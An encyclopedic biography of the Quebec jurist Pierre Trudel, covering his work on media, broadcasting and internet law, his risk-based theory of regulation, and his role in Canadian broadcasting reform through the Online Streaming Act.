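# Pierre Trudel: Quebec scholar of information law

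## Legal training and career at the Université de Montréal

Pierre Trudel is a Canadian jurist and emeritus professor at the Faculty of Law of the Université de Montréal. His field is information law (in French, *droit de l'information*), the rules on producing, circulating and withholding information, which includes media law, privacy and internet law. He was teaching in this area by 1979. He has since written books on broadcasting and the internet, and he directed research for a federal task force on broadcasting from 1986 to 1988. He is also known in Quebec for his column in the Montreal daily *Le Devoir*.

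Information law has no clear boundaries. In *Droit de l'information et de la communication*, the plan for an evening course, Trudel (2008) defines the field by a type of situation in which a sender and a receiver who are some distance apart come into contact, and the law governs what passes between them. He concedes that far more rules fit this description than one course can cover.

If a radio host says on air that a local builder cheats his customers, the builder can sue for the damage to his reputation. Under Quebec civil law, he has to establish a fault, a financial or moral harm, and a causal link between them. To decide whether the host committed a fault, Trudel's students had to consider not only whether the words were true but also the setting of the broadcast, whether the builder was a public figure, the public interest in the matter, and whether the host had behaved reasonably.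 A host who was only giving an opinion could plead fair comment, which requires a subject of public interest, an honest intention and a reasonable conclusion.

If a hospital clerk sends a patient's file to someone with no right to see it, the patient has a complaint even if everything in the file is true, because the wrong lies in the disclosure. The case is harder if the recipient is a reporter, who also has secrets to keep. In *Les fondements de la protection des sources journalistiques*, a paper for Quebec's public inquiry into the confidentiality of journalists' sources, Trudel explains that the two kinds of secrecy rest on different grounds. Medical secrecy protects the patient, who is the source of the information, while a reporter's promise to a source serves the public, which might otherwise never learn of the matter. Many such sources break a law, an employment contract or an oath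 by talking, and Trudel argues that they would have no real protection if it depended on their good conduct. The reporter may therefore have good grounds for refusing to name the clerk, even if the clerk wronged the patient.

### Training and early work

Trudel holds a master of laws (LL.M.) from the Université de Montréal, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Broadcasting and Telecommunications Legislative Review Panel*, a page of biographies of the experts who began reviewing Canada's communications statutes in 2018. He is also a lawyer, and signed *L'intérêt public*, a conference paper from the mid-1990s, as a member of the Barreau du Québec, the provincial bar.

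In May 2021, Trudel told the House of Commons heritage committee that he had been teaching the Broadcasting Act, the federal statute on radio and television, since 1979 (openparliament.ca). The act gives the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) its powers over broadcasters.

By 1985 Trudel was publishing from the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), the faculty's research centre for public law. His survey of Canadian writing on information law, *Aperçu des travaux publiés au Canada sur le droit de l'information* (Trudel, 1985), shows the state of the field early in his career. Most of the literature dealt with the constitutional division of powers, freedom of expression, the civil and criminal liability of the media, press law or broadcasting law. The division of powers had probably drawn the most attention to the field. In the 1970s the courts heard a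 series of disputes over whether Ottawa or the provinces could legislate on cable television. By 1985 nobody seriously doubted federal authority over radio signals, but control over programme content remained a concern.

He found gaps in other areas, writing that there were excellent analyses of freedom of expression as a principle but very few studies of how it operates alongside the right to privacy or to honour. One of the exceptions he listed was his own article on freedom of information as a limit on judges' power to punish contempt of court. Writing on media liability mostly described the law in force. He did not criticize it for this, since these descriptions would allow others to ask more complex questions.

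In the subtitle of *Droit du public à l'information et vie privée*, Trudel and Abran (1992) ask whether the public's right to information and the right to privacy are irreconcilable. *L'intérêt public* offers an answer of sorts. Legislatures proclaim such rights in general terms and rarely state all their limits in advance, so conflicts emerge case by case. Lawyers then turn to the public interest, which Trudel regards as a tool for weighing rights against each other, not as a right in itself.

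Where people agree strongly on what the public interest requires, the legislature can settle the matter. Trudel's example is the Criminal Code's rule on sexual offences, under which a judge must ban publication of the complainant's identity if the complainant, a witness or the prosecutor asks. Where agreement is weaker, the legislature names a general interest and leaves the rest to the judge, as with the power to clear a courtroom in the interest of public morals. Trudel anticipates the objection that this invites arbitrary decisions. He replies that decisions become arbitrary when judges ignore the range of meanings people give to the public interest, and that a fixed list of what counts would soon prove unworkable. He admits that this approach is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to find the law in the statutes alone. Editors who must decide on deadline whether to print a name face much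 the same difficulty.

### The Centre de recherche en droit public

This way of thinking fit well with the CRDP's work. The centre grew out of a research group that the Université de Montréal set up in 1962 at the request of Paul Gérin-Lajoie, then a minister in the Quebec government. In its annual report for 2023, the CRDP describes the founding aim as seeing law as something that evolves. In the 1980s the sociologist Guy Rocher and the jurist Andrée Lajoie worked there, with colleagues at McGill University, on "internormativity", the interaction between state law and other bodies of norms. A norm here is any rule that guides conduct in practice, whether it comes from a statute, a contract, a custom or a technical design. Université Laval joined the collaboration around 2000. The researchers shared a belief in legal pluralism, the view that several such bodies of norms operate in a society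 at the same time. Its adherents called themselves the "école de Montréal" and opposed legal positivism, which, roughly, identifies law with the rules that official sources lay down.

*L'intérêt public* applies the same idea to the press. Trudel writes there that state law borrows most of its norms rather than creating them. A judge deciding whether a newspaper acted with normal care will look at how careful journalists work, and so professional ethics enters the judgment. He quotes the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, who held that a legal rule can appropriate any other social rule, but not the reverse. Trudel saw an advantage in this borrowing because it gives the courts the profession's expertise and some of its legitimacy. He was warier some two decades later, when he complained in the paper on journalists' sources that Quebec courts had given professional ethics too large a place in civil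 liability, so that some journalists had come to see their own code as a trap.

Trudel directed the CRDP from 1990 to 1995, according to *Pierre Trudel*, a biographical note from CAN-TECH Law, an association of technology lawyers. He remained a professor there afterwards. The note also lists visiting professorships, without dates, at Université Laval in Quebec City, Paris II (Panthéon-Assas) and Namur in Belgium. The centre has grown a good deal since his term and now formally includes McGill and Laval. In 2023 it had 41 member researchers and 215 publications. Its research programme cites Trudel twice, for work on digital platforms and on the digitisation of justice.

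### The L.R. Wilson Chair

In 2003 Trudel became the first holder of the L.R. Wilson Chair in information technology and electronic commerce law at the CRDP. ITBusiness.ca reported at the launch that it was thought to be the first Canadian chair of its kind. Lynton R. Wilson, the chairman of Nortel Networks and a former head of the telecommunications company BCE, gave $750,000. Two law firms, the Quebec liquor commission, Bell Canada and two Montreal businessmen also contributed. ITBusiness.ca put the total at $1.5 million, although the gifts it lists add up to $1.7 million. Several of the donors had a commercial stake in the rules the chair would study.

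The purpose of the L.R. Wilson Chair, according to its *Mission and Objectives*, was to research legal norms "that could facilitate interactions on the Internet". This meant finding out how far existing law could govern online trade and other exchanges, and building expertise in contracts, intellectual property, human rights and dispute prevention. The founders also wanted strategies for doing business online, including mediation and arbitration over the network.

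At the launch, Trudel talked mostly about practical problems. He said that information people sent to hospitals over the internet often ended up in the wrong hands, and he also mentioned intellectual property and the protection of children. The chair would produce reference tools for judges and lawyers in an area where, he said, there was often "no black and white solution". It would not intervene in lawsuits.

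ITBusiness.ca illustrated the difficulty with a dispute over an English-only website that a Quebec minister, Louise Beaudoin, wanted to shut down under the province's language laws. The owner answered that 95 per cent of his sales were in the United States and that Quebec had no jurisdiction in cyberspace. Trudel doubted that the internet would ever have its own court. He expected existing bodies such as UNESCO to become more involved, and he pointed to a service in Dublin for settling consumer disputes online, which his department had helped to set up. He thought each dispute had to be dealt with on its own facts, as he had also argued about the public interest in the 1990s.

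Much of the launch was a statement of intent. The Dublin service, teaching and supervision are more concrete results. *Internet et la liberté d'expression* (Toussaint, 2003) is a master's thesis on criticism of oligopolies online, written under Trudel's direction in a master's option devoted to information technology law. Trudel's own research in these years and just after covered electronic commerce, privacy, online health services, connected objects, the assessment of legal risk and methods for drafting rules of conduct in networks. He seems to have used the chair to continue working on information law as a whole.

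Vincent Gautrais succeeded Trudel as holder of the L.R. Wilson Chair on 1 June 2015. According to the chair's *Équipe*, Gautrais had held the university's chair in security and internet law for the previous ten years and had written a doctoral thesis on international electronic contracts. His background was in business law, whereas Trudel had come from broadcasting and the press.

### Teaching

In winter 2008, Trudel taught a course on Tuesday evenings, from seven to ten, in the university's faculty of continuing education. According to the course plan, it was open to people who wanted to discover how law deals with "immaterial realities", and one of its aims was to help them turn legal rules into working methods for producing and publishing information.

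The first class introduced *rationalités*, the values in whose name people demand a rule, and *techniques de réglementation*, the means by which those who want the rule impose it. In radio, for example, traditional reasons for regulating broadcasters include the scarcity of frequencies and the influence of electronic media on their audience. The techniques include statutes, CRTC licence conditions, policy statements and industry self-regulation. A student who knows the reason for a rule can ask whether that reason still holds when the technology changes. Trudel thought it futile to learn the field from statutes and judgments alone, partly because they change so fast and partly because notions such as privacy have no fixed meaning.

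The course then covered freedom of expression, reputation, the media and the courts, privacy and the right to one's image. Two weeks on broadcasting regulation followed, then hate propaganda, the CRTC, and two weeks on press councils and other forms of self-regulation. The final evening was the only one on the internet, and Trudel used it to ask how principles from the earlier weeks carry over to networks. He held a chair in internet law when he taught the course in 2008, but he had deliberately given priority to the mass media.

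Most classes came with questions for discussion, and many had no safe answer:

- A newspaper had published a caricature of the politician Mario Dumont dressed as a Hasidic Jew. Did it break any rule in force in Quebec, and if not, could a Canadian legislature validly punish it?
- The CRTC had refused in 2004 to renew the licence of the Quebec City radio station CHOI-FM. What would the student have done in its place?
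- The Supreme Court had ruled in 1998 for a young woman whose photograph a magazine had published without her consent. What should one now tell a photographer?
- Was the CRTC right to exempt all internet services from its broadcasting rules?

Students chose one question from the course and answered it in about 2,500 words. The answer counted for a quarter of the mark and a final examination for the rest. The questions placed students in the role of a regulator, adviser or legislator at least as often as that of a judge. This is consistent with Trudel's view that competence in law increasingly means being able to act while the rules are changing.

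### Royal Society and emeritus status

The Royal Society of Canada elected Trudel a fellow of its Academy of Social Sciences in 2017. In its citation, the society credits him with a significant contribution to knowledge of information law in Canada and abroad, and calls him a pioneer in "structuring and theorizing" the law on the production and circulation of information in analog and digital settings (Royal Society of Canada, 2017).

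The citation's wording is apt if read narrowly. The study of communications law in Canada predates Trudel's work. His own 1985 survey lists writing going back decades, including a 1968 article on television content by Peter Grant, a Toronto lawyer whom Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also describes as a pioneer of the field. But the survey lists little writing that treated the press, broadcasting and privacy as parts of one subject with common principles, and the claim for Trudel is strongest there. The citation is a few lines long and names none of his works, so the evidence for it has to come from his books.

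He was still a full professor on 27 January 2022, when he spoke on a panel about reform of the Broadcasting Act, according to the programme, the Coalition pour la diversité des expressions culturelles' *Protéger et promouvoir la diversité des expressions culturelles dans l'environnement numérique* (2022). By June 2024 he was professor emeritus.

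## Books on media law and the law of the internet

Four books published between 1981 and 2021 are the best test of the Royal Society's claim that Trudel gave information law a structure. He wrote the first three with colleagues and the last alone. In between, he developed an account of internet law in articles. In this account, statutes are only one of several sources of rules, which work largely by raising or lowering people's risks.

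### The right to information

*Le droit à l'information* (1981), by Trudel, J. Boucher, R. Piotte and J.-M. Brisson, dealt with how the public's right to information emerged and how far the law had recognised it. It also examined how judges used the public's interest in being informed to set the limits of free expression. In *Manifeste pour le droit à l'information*, Claude Jean Devirieux (2009) says the book followed up and deepened his own 1971 essay, and complains that little besides conference volumes has appeared since. Devirieux, a communications consultant, is not a neutral judge of the book, since he thanks Trudel for advice and reports that Trudel considered the 1971 essay a pioneering work.

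A year after the book, *Réflexion pour une approche critique de la notion de droit à l'information* (Trudel, 1982) discussed an international dispute in which developing countries wanted a "new world order" of communication, while Western governments and media defended the free flow of information. Both sides invoked the right to information, and Trudel found this agreement suspicious.

Trudel begins with the word "right". Giving one person a right to something puts an obligation on someone else, so a public right to information must impose duties on those who transmit information. Yet most international lawyers, and Quebec's press council, treated the phrase "right to information" as another name for the freedom to publish. Trudel argues that people who invoke the public's right to information without deducing any duty for the media from it are using the public to justify the claims of those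 who transmit information.

He then looks at what judges had protected. The European Commission of Human Rights had accepted that prisons could keep information from inmates, and had found no general right to airtime. In 1979, however, the European Court of Human Rights put the public's right to be informed first. It ruled 11 to 9 for the *Sunday Times*, which English courts had stopped from publishing an article on the drug thalidomide while lawsuits were under way. Trudel points out that the judgment protected a newspaper that wanted to publish, and would not help a reader whose newspaper preferred to keep quiet. In the same year the Supreme Court of Canada sided with the *Vancouver Sun*, which had refused an advertisement from a gay rights group. Trudel concludes from this that freedom of expression in Canada was nothing other than freedom of enterprise.

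Trudel's explanation is that information has value, and people who hold it usually let it circulate only when it is in their interest. Countries that championed the free flow of news were often reluctant to share scientific and technical data, and some governments that complained about this restricted the news at home. Trudel preferred a "right to communicate", an idea from Jean d'Arcy that an international commission under Seán MacBride had taken up. He thought it could support a right of reply, duties of fairness for broadcasters and perhaps newspapers, and a balance between foreign and national content. He admitted that some rulers might use the idea to suppress freedom, and that it would probably remain an ideal for a long time.

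The step from rights to duties is sound, but it does not settle who owes the duty. A law on access to government documents, for example, gives the public a real right but imposes no duty on newspapers. Trudel includes access measures in his proposals, but he directs most of his argument at the media. His method of taking a principle that everybody endorses and asking what it obliges anyone to do is the more durable part of the article.

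### The broadcasting treatise

*Droit de la radio et de la télévision* (1991), which Trudel wrote with France Abran, has 1,180 pages. It starts with the history of Canadian broadcasting policy, the international setting and the constitution. It then describes the powers of the federal government and the CRTC, and the rules on ownership and advertising. Next it covers the different kinds of broadcasting business, with topics such as Telesat Canada's satellite monopoly, quotas for Canadian programmes and the fees that cable companies may charge. Community stations have a chapter of their own.

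The length is due partly to how little the statute settles. At a 1990 conference, Trudel had described the federal broadcasting law as mainly a statement of values that leaves a great deal to the bodies applying it. A lawyer therefore also needs the CRTC's decisions, its circulars and the industry's own codes. Some authors think that when the CRTC's regulations refer to rules the industry has written, the CRTC is illegally delegating a power that Parliament gave to it alone.

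Vague words in the statute are another difficulty. The Centre d'études sur les médias (2025), a media research centre, recounts that its director, Florian Sauvageau, asked Trudel and Abran what "quality" meant and did not get a simple answer. Trudel had already published an article in 1989 on the standard of "high-quality" programming in the broadcasting legislation.

Marcel Lacoursière, a law student at the University of Ottawa, reviewed the treatise in a set of notices by Lévesque, Laliberté and colleagues (1993), headed *Denis Le May, Le Code civil du Québec en tableaux synoptiques* after the first book in it. He called the treatise a "bible" of the field and expected it to become an essential tool. But he thought the authorities divided up the roles in the industry mainly to protect commercial markets, and that such a technical book could lead readers to miss the real reasons for the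 authorities' decisions. A short notice by a student is weak evidence of how the profession received the work, but his complaint resembles the one Trudel himself had made in 1982 about lawyers who repeated the principle of free flow without asking whose interests it served.

### *Droit du cyberespace* and the 2000 article

The next treatise, *Droit du cyberespace* (1997), by Trudel, Abran, Karim Benyekhlef and S. Hein, is longer still, at 1,300 pages. One of its methods was to ask whether a participant in online communication most resembled a publisher, a broadcaster or a carrier such as a railway, since most legal systems had already settled the duties of each.

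Three years later, in *Quel droit et quelle régulation dans le cyberespace*, Trudel (2000) asked where the rules of the internet come from. Writing in a sociology journal, he criticized his own profession, saying that specialists in private law refused to look at public law and that specialists in public law cultivated their ignorance of private law. Neither approach worked well for the internet, where a single transaction could fall under media law, contract law and consumer law at once.

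His account begins with sovereignty, which he thought was moving partly away from states. Some of it goes to users, who can look for material wherever it is lawful and who take on more of the risk when they deal with an unreliable site. More goes to network operators. Trudel observes that people connect to a particular network rather than to the internet as such, and that its operator often knows who they are, can measure their traffic and can set conditions for access. Since these networks are usually located in some country's territory, governments can still exercise authority over them.

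States therefore keep a good deal of power. They decide who must answer for harm, how people prove their identity and which material is illegal. Trudel says that a state regulates what people do on the internet, but no more regulates the internet itself than it regulates water or air. He calls it magical thinking to suppose that the reasons for state regulation would disappear.

The reasons for a rule may change, however. Broadcasting regulation assumed that a state could determine what went on the air, but internet users can get around such control. Protecting children and privacy matters as much as before. Where the reason for a rule still holds but the technique no longer works, Trudel wants legislators to look for another. He also warns that the choice of words can prejudge the answer. For example, companies that called themselves mere plumbing were trying to avoid responsibility for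 content, an issue he later pursued in his writing on intermediary liability.

The article also separates rules of coordination from rules of conduct. Driving on the right is a rule of coordination, because the side does not matter much as long as everyone picks the same one. The allocation of domain names is similar, and internet communities had managed such things fairly well. Racist propaganda was harder for them to handle, because people disagree about the underlying values, and the disagreements multiply as more cultures come online. For such questions Trudel again favours open standards like the "public interest", which he says keep the law in touch with practice.

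Trudel ends with four sources of rules: technical architecture, contracts shaped by the market, self-regulation and state law. In what he calls co-regulation, the state sets aims and intervenes when something goes clearly wrong, while much of the day-to-day regulation comes from the other three sources. How well this protects people depends on whether the private rules support the public aims, and he acknowledges that the influence of state law varies accordingly.

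### Lex electronica

The term *lex electronica* refers to the rules that grow out of online activity itself. Vincent Gautrais, Guy Lefebvre and Benyekhlef used it in the title of a 1997 article. Trudel took it up in a book chapter, *La Lex Electronica* (Trudel, 2001), and in *Lex electronica* (Trudel, 2024), an entry for a dictionary of norms that the L.R. Wilson Chair supports. He calls it a metaphor and models it on *lex mercatoria*, the law of merchants.

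The comparison draws on medieval trade fairs, where merchants from different places followed shared customs. In 1994 the legal scholar Trotter Hardy noticed that customs were forming on the internet in much the same way. Merchant law, as he described it, supplemented the other laws that might apply.

In his 2024 entry, Trudel names technical configurations, contractual practices and usages as the three main sources. He leaves out state law, which he counted among the sources in 2000, because he now describes only the rules that arise outside the state.

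Technical architecture is the hardware, software, standards and settings that determine who can use the network's resources and how. People can usually disobey a legal rule and face the consequences, but architecture may make disobedience impossible. Some states deliberately use it this way, with firewalls and proxy servers that control what comes in from abroad. Architecture can also affect regulation as a by-product of other choices. The engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols wanted a robust network, and the resulting decentralised system proved hard for governments to regulate.

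Much of this thinking comes from two American scholars, whom Trudel credits. Lawrence Lessig argued that four constraints shape behaviour: the market, the law, social norms and nature, with "code" taking the place of nature in cyberspace. Joel Reidenberg used the name *lex informatica* for the rules that technology and networks impose on flows of information. He stressed that designers make policy when they choose a default setting, which then applies automatically and without a court. For Reidenberg, the architecture reflects its designers' choices and is not itself the source of the rule. Trudel prefers the word "architecture" to "code", following Graham Greenleaf, who wanted to include the physical parts of the network.

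Cookies are Trudel's best example. A web server needs to recognise a visitor who moves from one page to another. An online shop, for instance, has to know that the person on the payment page is the one who filled the basket. Engineers designed the cookie, a small identifying file, for this purpose. Marketing companies then found a way to use it to combine the information that people had given to different sites, and cookies became a means of trading personal data. No legislature had decided that companies could follow people from site to site, but the technology allowed it, and in practice that was the rule. The example also shows a limit of *lex electronica* as a form of self-government, because the people whose data changed hands had little part in making the rule.

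Trudel gives contracts a central place because most online dealings begin with some act of consent. A contract can cross borders, and the parties can largely apply it themselves. He reports Hardy's point that low communication costs allow contracts to govern far more than dealings between two people. He also says that when the parties are unequal in strength, someone must monitor contractual practices to keep the results fair. This matters because a user who must accept a company's terms or go without the service has consented only in a weak sense.

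Usages are practices that a community comes to expect of its members. The "netiquette" of early internet users, for example, condemned abusive language, chain letters and messages that clogged the network. Trudel concedes that state law is more stable, but usages stay closer to the participants and adapt faster. Model laws, technical standards bodies and online arbitration help put such rules into writing. Domain name disputes were the first to go regularly to online procedures, which drew on pilot projects such as CyberTribunal. Trudel had described that project in a 1998 article with Gautrais and Benyekhlef.

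In 1996 David Johnson and David Post gave the most radical answer that Trudel discusses to the question of how far such rules can work without the state. They argued that national laws depend on territory and cyberspace has no territorial markers, so lawyers should treat it as a distinct place with its own law. Post added that users could easily escape the rules of any particular state. Reidenberg disagreed. He thought that people need stability and consequences online as they do elsewhere, and that the law may regulate the design of technology. Trudel cites Margot Kaminski's remark that Reidenberg's view was not popular among internet scholars in the late 1990s.

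Trudel is closer to Reidenberg. His 2000 argument that networks have a location is probably the best reply to Johnson and Post, because a state that cannot catch a distant user may still be able to give orders to the company that connects them. His position is less clear in his 2024 conclusion, where he describes *lex electronica* as the foundation for norms "independent" of national legal orders. This is consistent with the earlier article if the norms are independent in origin but still within the reach of a court. Trudel supports this reading when he says that the norms form a supplementary body of rules within which people negotiate their contracts.

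The entry extends the idea to machine learning, citing Karni Chagal-Feferkorn and Niva Elkin-Koren, who argued in 2021 that decisions by AI systems can be a form of governance because they generate norms, shape practices and coordinate behaviour. Governments and companies can use them in social benefits, education, immigration and city management. Chagal-Feferkorn and Elkin-Koren call this form of governance "Lex AI" and think it may resemble collective action through algorithms more than self-government. Trudel summarizes their argument in one paragraph and does not develop it. Most of his own examples date from the 1990s, and several passages repeat the 2000 article almost word for word. The entry explains the theory well but is a poor guide to how platforms and AI systems make rules today.

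### Law as the management of risk

From about 2008, Trudel used risk to tell which of the many sources of rules count in practice. Media@McGill's *A Conversation with Pierre Trudel* (2008), the announcement of a public talk in Montreal, describes internet regulation as the combination of rules and mechanisms that increase or reduce risk for users and others. On this view, the internet was plainly regulated, and the useful question was by whom and how. Trudel applied the idea to personal information in *Privacy Protection on the Internet* (Trudel, 2009) and stated it in full in *Web 2.0 Regulation* (Trudel, 2010).

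Trudel starts from the observation that nobody tries to obey every national law that could in theory apply to a website, even though the site is visible almost everywhere. He argues that people comply with a norm when it creates enough risk to make compliance worthwhile. Legal risk is the chance of having to answer for an act in law. A statute that nobody expects a court to enforce creates very little legal risk, while a contract or a technical setting may matter a great deal.

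Those who manage a risk also pass part of it on to others. If a state makes a company liable for misusing customers' data, the company will write new duties into its contracts with suppliers, who may redesign their software or tighten the terms they offer to users. Trudel sees the internet as a network of points linked in this way, where how far each can impose rules depends on how much risk it can create for the others. No state is sovereign over the whole network, but each can still create risks for people within its reach.

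Trudel sorts the risks of user-generated sites by whether they come from behaviour, configuration or regulation. A remark about someone's work may be lawful among a few colleagues but defamatory once a wider public reads it. A site design that lets any member post remarks about other people or photographs of them puts those people at risk. A news report may be legitimate while the event is topical, but an archive keeps it searchable long after anyone needs it to understand the news. He argues that the effort needed to find information used to protect privacy and reputation by default, and that the internet has eroded this protection.

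In slides for a talk in Brussels, Trudel (2012) distinguishes risks to society, which lead states to regulate, from legal risk, which makes the regulation effective. This distinction helps answer the objection that such a theory reduces law to a calculation of penalties. A rich company might decide that a fine is worth paying, and on Trudel's account the norm would then have failed in practice, but the theory does not imply that the company was entitled to break it. Nor does the theory establish which risks a state ought to create. For that, Trudel still needs the values behind the rules, which he had insisted on in 2000.

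### *Droits, libertés et risques des médias*

The last of the four books, *Droits, libertés et risques des médias* (Trudel, 2021), applies this thinking to the decision to publish. Trudel wrote it alone. The Presses de l'Université Laval published it in Quebec, and in July 2022 Hermann published an edition of 322 pages, less than a third the length of the broadcasting treatise.

According to the summary of the Hermann edition, *Droits, libertés et risques des médias* (Trudel, 2022) starts from the premise that the media, and everyone else who helps to spread information, must be able to use all the latitude the law allows them. Trudel explains the main rights and freedoms, then the legal risks that anyone should assess before making information public. An editor with a story about a named person, for example, has to consider what could go wrong legally and how likely it is, as well as whether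 a rule forbids the story.

Media that disregard other people's rights may do real harm, but overly restrictive rules can keep the public from learning what it needs to know about its own affairs. An editor who overestimates the legal risk may therefore do the public a disservice by dropping a lawful story. Trudel's emphasis has shifted since 1982, when he wanted the public's right to information to impose duties on the media. In the 2021 book, he is at least as concerned that the media know how much freedom they have.

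In later slides, Trudel (2023) contrasts traditional media with online platforms, which he thinks need a different approach even though both profit from the public's attention. A media company gathers an audience, takes editorial responsibility, and answers for any defamation or misleading advertising it distributes. Platforms make money from attention by using algorithms to process masses of data, and Trudel thinks the quality of information on them has to be treated as a matter of risk.

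## Advice to public bodies on broadcasting, privacy and the press

Trudel has spent part of his career advising lawmakers. He has often recommended that a statute state its aim and leave a regulator or judge room to apply it, an approach similar to the one in his 1990s writing on the public interest. Broadcasting is the hardest test of this approach because so much depends on how the regulator applies the statute.

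### From the 1986 task force to the 2020 review

From 1986 to 1988 Trudel was research director of the federal Task Force on Broadcasting Policy, usually known as the Caplan-Sauvageau task force after its chairs, Gerald Caplan and Florian Sauvageau. The task force called for a new Broadcasting Act that would recognise community stations as a separate sector and treat French-language broadcasting as distinct from English. It also proposed a non-commercial public television channel, which no government created. Parliament passed a new act in 1991. Trudel told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage (2022) that he had helped draft it, and he credited the task force with the act.

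He also told the committee that the 1991 act was based on the simple idea that companies that benefit from a Canadian audience should help pay for Canadian programmes. Internet services escaped this obligation. Bouchard (2024), in *Le rôle de l'État dans la régulation des plateformes*, traces this to 1999, when the CRTC exempted them from its rules.

In June 2018 the federal government appointed a panel, including Trudel, to review its communications laws (Government of Canada, 2018; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, panel biographies). The main proposal in the panel's report, *Canada's communications future* (Broadcasting and Telecommunications Legislative Review Panel, 2020), was to bring all services that provide media content to Canadians under the Broadcasting Act and the CRTC, including those of foreign companies with no office in Canada.

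An online service with significant Canadian revenues would register with the CRTC instead of applying for a licence, and its obligations would depend on its activities. Services that choose their own catalogue, such as Netflix, would have to spend part of their programme budgets on Canadian programmes. Services that carry users' uploads, such as YouTube, or package other companies' offerings would pay a levy. The CRTC would set the percentages and could exempt a service if regulating it would not help cultural policy. The panel rejected an extra charge on subscribers, the so-called Netflix tax, and thought prices need not rise. That view was optimistic, because on Trudel's own account of legal risk, companies pass part of their burdens on to others, and subscribers are the obvious candidates.

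### The Online Streaming Act

Trudel recalled in 2022 that the panel had wanted an entirely new communications act. The government instead amended the old one through Bill C-11, the Online Streaming Act, which received royal assent on 27 April 2023 (CRTC, 2023). The amended act covers "online undertakings", businesses that transmit programmes to the public over the internet. They need no licence but must obey the CRTC's orders and regulations or face fines.

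In *La loi canadienne sur la diffusion en continue en ligne*, Trudel defends the act's approach, in which Parliament sets objectives and the CRTC turns them into duties for particular companies after public consultation. The act itself does not specify how many Canadian films Netflix must offer or where on the screen they should appear. Canada's statutes on transport and telecommunications work similarly. He thinks that detailed statutes cannot keep up with online services, and that nobody would regulate YouTube the same way as a radio station. A quota of airtime, for instance, makes little sense on a service where each viewer picks a programme.

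He attaches conditions to these broad powers. The CRTC's members must be expert and independent, its decisions must be transparent, and it must listen to users' groups as well as companies. He also asked Parliament to require a public hearing before the CRTC issues an order, since the bill left hearings to the CRTC's discretion.

A television's home screen can affect whether viewers find French-language content. When a viewer in Trois-Rivières switches on a new television, the home screen shows the apps and titles that the manufacturer and the streaming services have chosen to promote. She will probably pick one of those, even if the catalogue includes a Quebec series. Trudel argues that default settings have the effect of censoring works from minority communities, and that it is false to attribute local creators' invisibility to the public's free choice. He would require companies that configure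 devices for sale in Canada to give priority to local services and works.

The act partly addresses the problem. Online services that carry other broadcasters' programmes are supposed to make Canadian ones easy to find, including a fair proportion of original French-language programmes. The CRTC must also take into account that French is a minority language in North America. Trudel wants the CRTC's powers to be flexible because what makes a French series hard to find may change from a home screen one year to a recommendation algorithm the next.

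For the same reason, he attacked a clause that prevents the CRTC from ordering a company to use a particular algorithm or source code. Trudel (2022), in *Comparution au Comité permanent du patrimoine canadien*, called it "both unnecessary and dangerous", because the regulator would have to manage new technology with old tools. Parliament kept the clause, which probably limits the CRTC less than he says. The CRTC can still demand a result, such as a place for French-language series among the recommendations, and let the company write the software. It would then need data to check the result, and Trudel told the committee that regulators should have better access to the platforms' data.

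Two other witnesses at the same hearing had also worked on the 1991 act, and they thought the bill went much too far. Philip Palmer, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that broadcasting regulation had rested on the scarcity of frequencies. In the Comité permanent du patrimoine canadien's *Témoignages* (2022), the French record of the hearing, he points out that Canadians run 160,000 channels on YouTube alone. He also doubted that the federal government had jurisdiction over services that do not use radio waves. Timothy Denton, a former CRTC commissioner, feared that the bill would increase the number of entities under the CRTC's authority from about 5,000 to several million.

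On jurisdiction, Trudel replied that federal power might have other grounds, such as the national interest. If Ottawa lacked the power, the provinces had it, so he expected some government to regulate eventually.

Oorbee Roy, who earns part of her living from skateboarding videos, raised a harder objection. She did not qualify for support as a producer of Canadian content, and she feared that fewer people would see her videos if the CRTC made platforms promote content that did qualify. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and one of the bill's best-known critics, devoted *In Their Own Words* (2022), an episode of his podcast Law Bytes, to what the committee had heard about the bill's harms. According to Denton, Geist had also suggested that Parliament could simply use streaming revenues to subsidise Canadian television.

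Trudel considered the fear of censorship baseless. Under the act, the CRTC may not infringe freedom of expression and may regulate only activities that have a demonstrable effect on broadcasting policy. Canadian courts had found the broadcasting legislation compatible with free expression, including in the case of the radio station CHOI-FM. He added that YouTube, Google and Facebook already regulated what people see online, and asked whether Canadians preferred this to a democratic process.

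The last point is his best one. The others would reassure someone who feared that the CRTC would take videos down, but Roy was worried about their ranking. A list of recommendations has limited space, so a rule that moves one video up moves another down, even if the CRTC stays within the law. Trudel can hardly dismiss this harm, since he speaks of censorship when a company's default settings push French-language works out of sight. Under the final act, people who upload videos to social media are not broadcasters and so are not regulated directly, but a rule for the platform could still affect who sees their work.

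Trudel's case also requires a capable regulator. Bouchard, a senior adviser at the CRTC from 2018 to 2023, doubts that the CRTC is capable enough. He writes that for almost 25 years television companies have had to label every programme by hand with the CRTC's own numbers, and that its staff rarely check them. In 2021 he and his colleagues compared the music Canadians chose on streaming services with the music algorithms selected for them. The preliminary results suggested that the algorithms favoured the most popular 1 per cent of artists and the big record companies. This supports Trudel's suspicion of algorithms, but the CRTC's senior managers did not consider the work a priority and it went no further. Trudel also wondered whether regulators who had been timid for decades could handle such an ambitious law.

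By late 2026 the act was still in force, but its payment system was in serious trouble. The CRTC had decided in 2024 that streaming services must make "base contributions" to Canadian content, and part of that decision was still before the courts. The government told the Federal Court of Appeal in a letter that it wanted to end the contributions, according to Global News' *Ottawa seeks to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ Cancon base contributions*. In June 2026 the government promised $600 million of public money. The streaming companies made no new payments by the 31 August deadline (Legree, 2026, *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act*). In September, an application to the CRTC described the government's request for a review of the payments as political interference (Legree, 2026, *Liberals accused of violating CRTC independence in regulatory challenge*).

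In *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*, Geist (2026) writes that the government's plan runs only to March 2027 and divides the money much as the CRTC had decided. He objects that the public will pay more than double what the streamers would have contributed. In November the government had still not issued the policy direction it had promised the CRTC.

The rules on making Canadian works visible, which matter more for Trudel's argument about French, have survived so far. Karadeglija (2026), in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules*, reported in August that the CRTC would proceed with them, although American opposition had helped to end trade talks between the two countries. The Gouvernement du Québec still argues in a cabinet memorandum that the province's own laws best protect its language and culture, partly because Parliament might repeal the federal act. Trudel predicted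 in 2022 that either Ottawa or the provinces would act, and both may do so.

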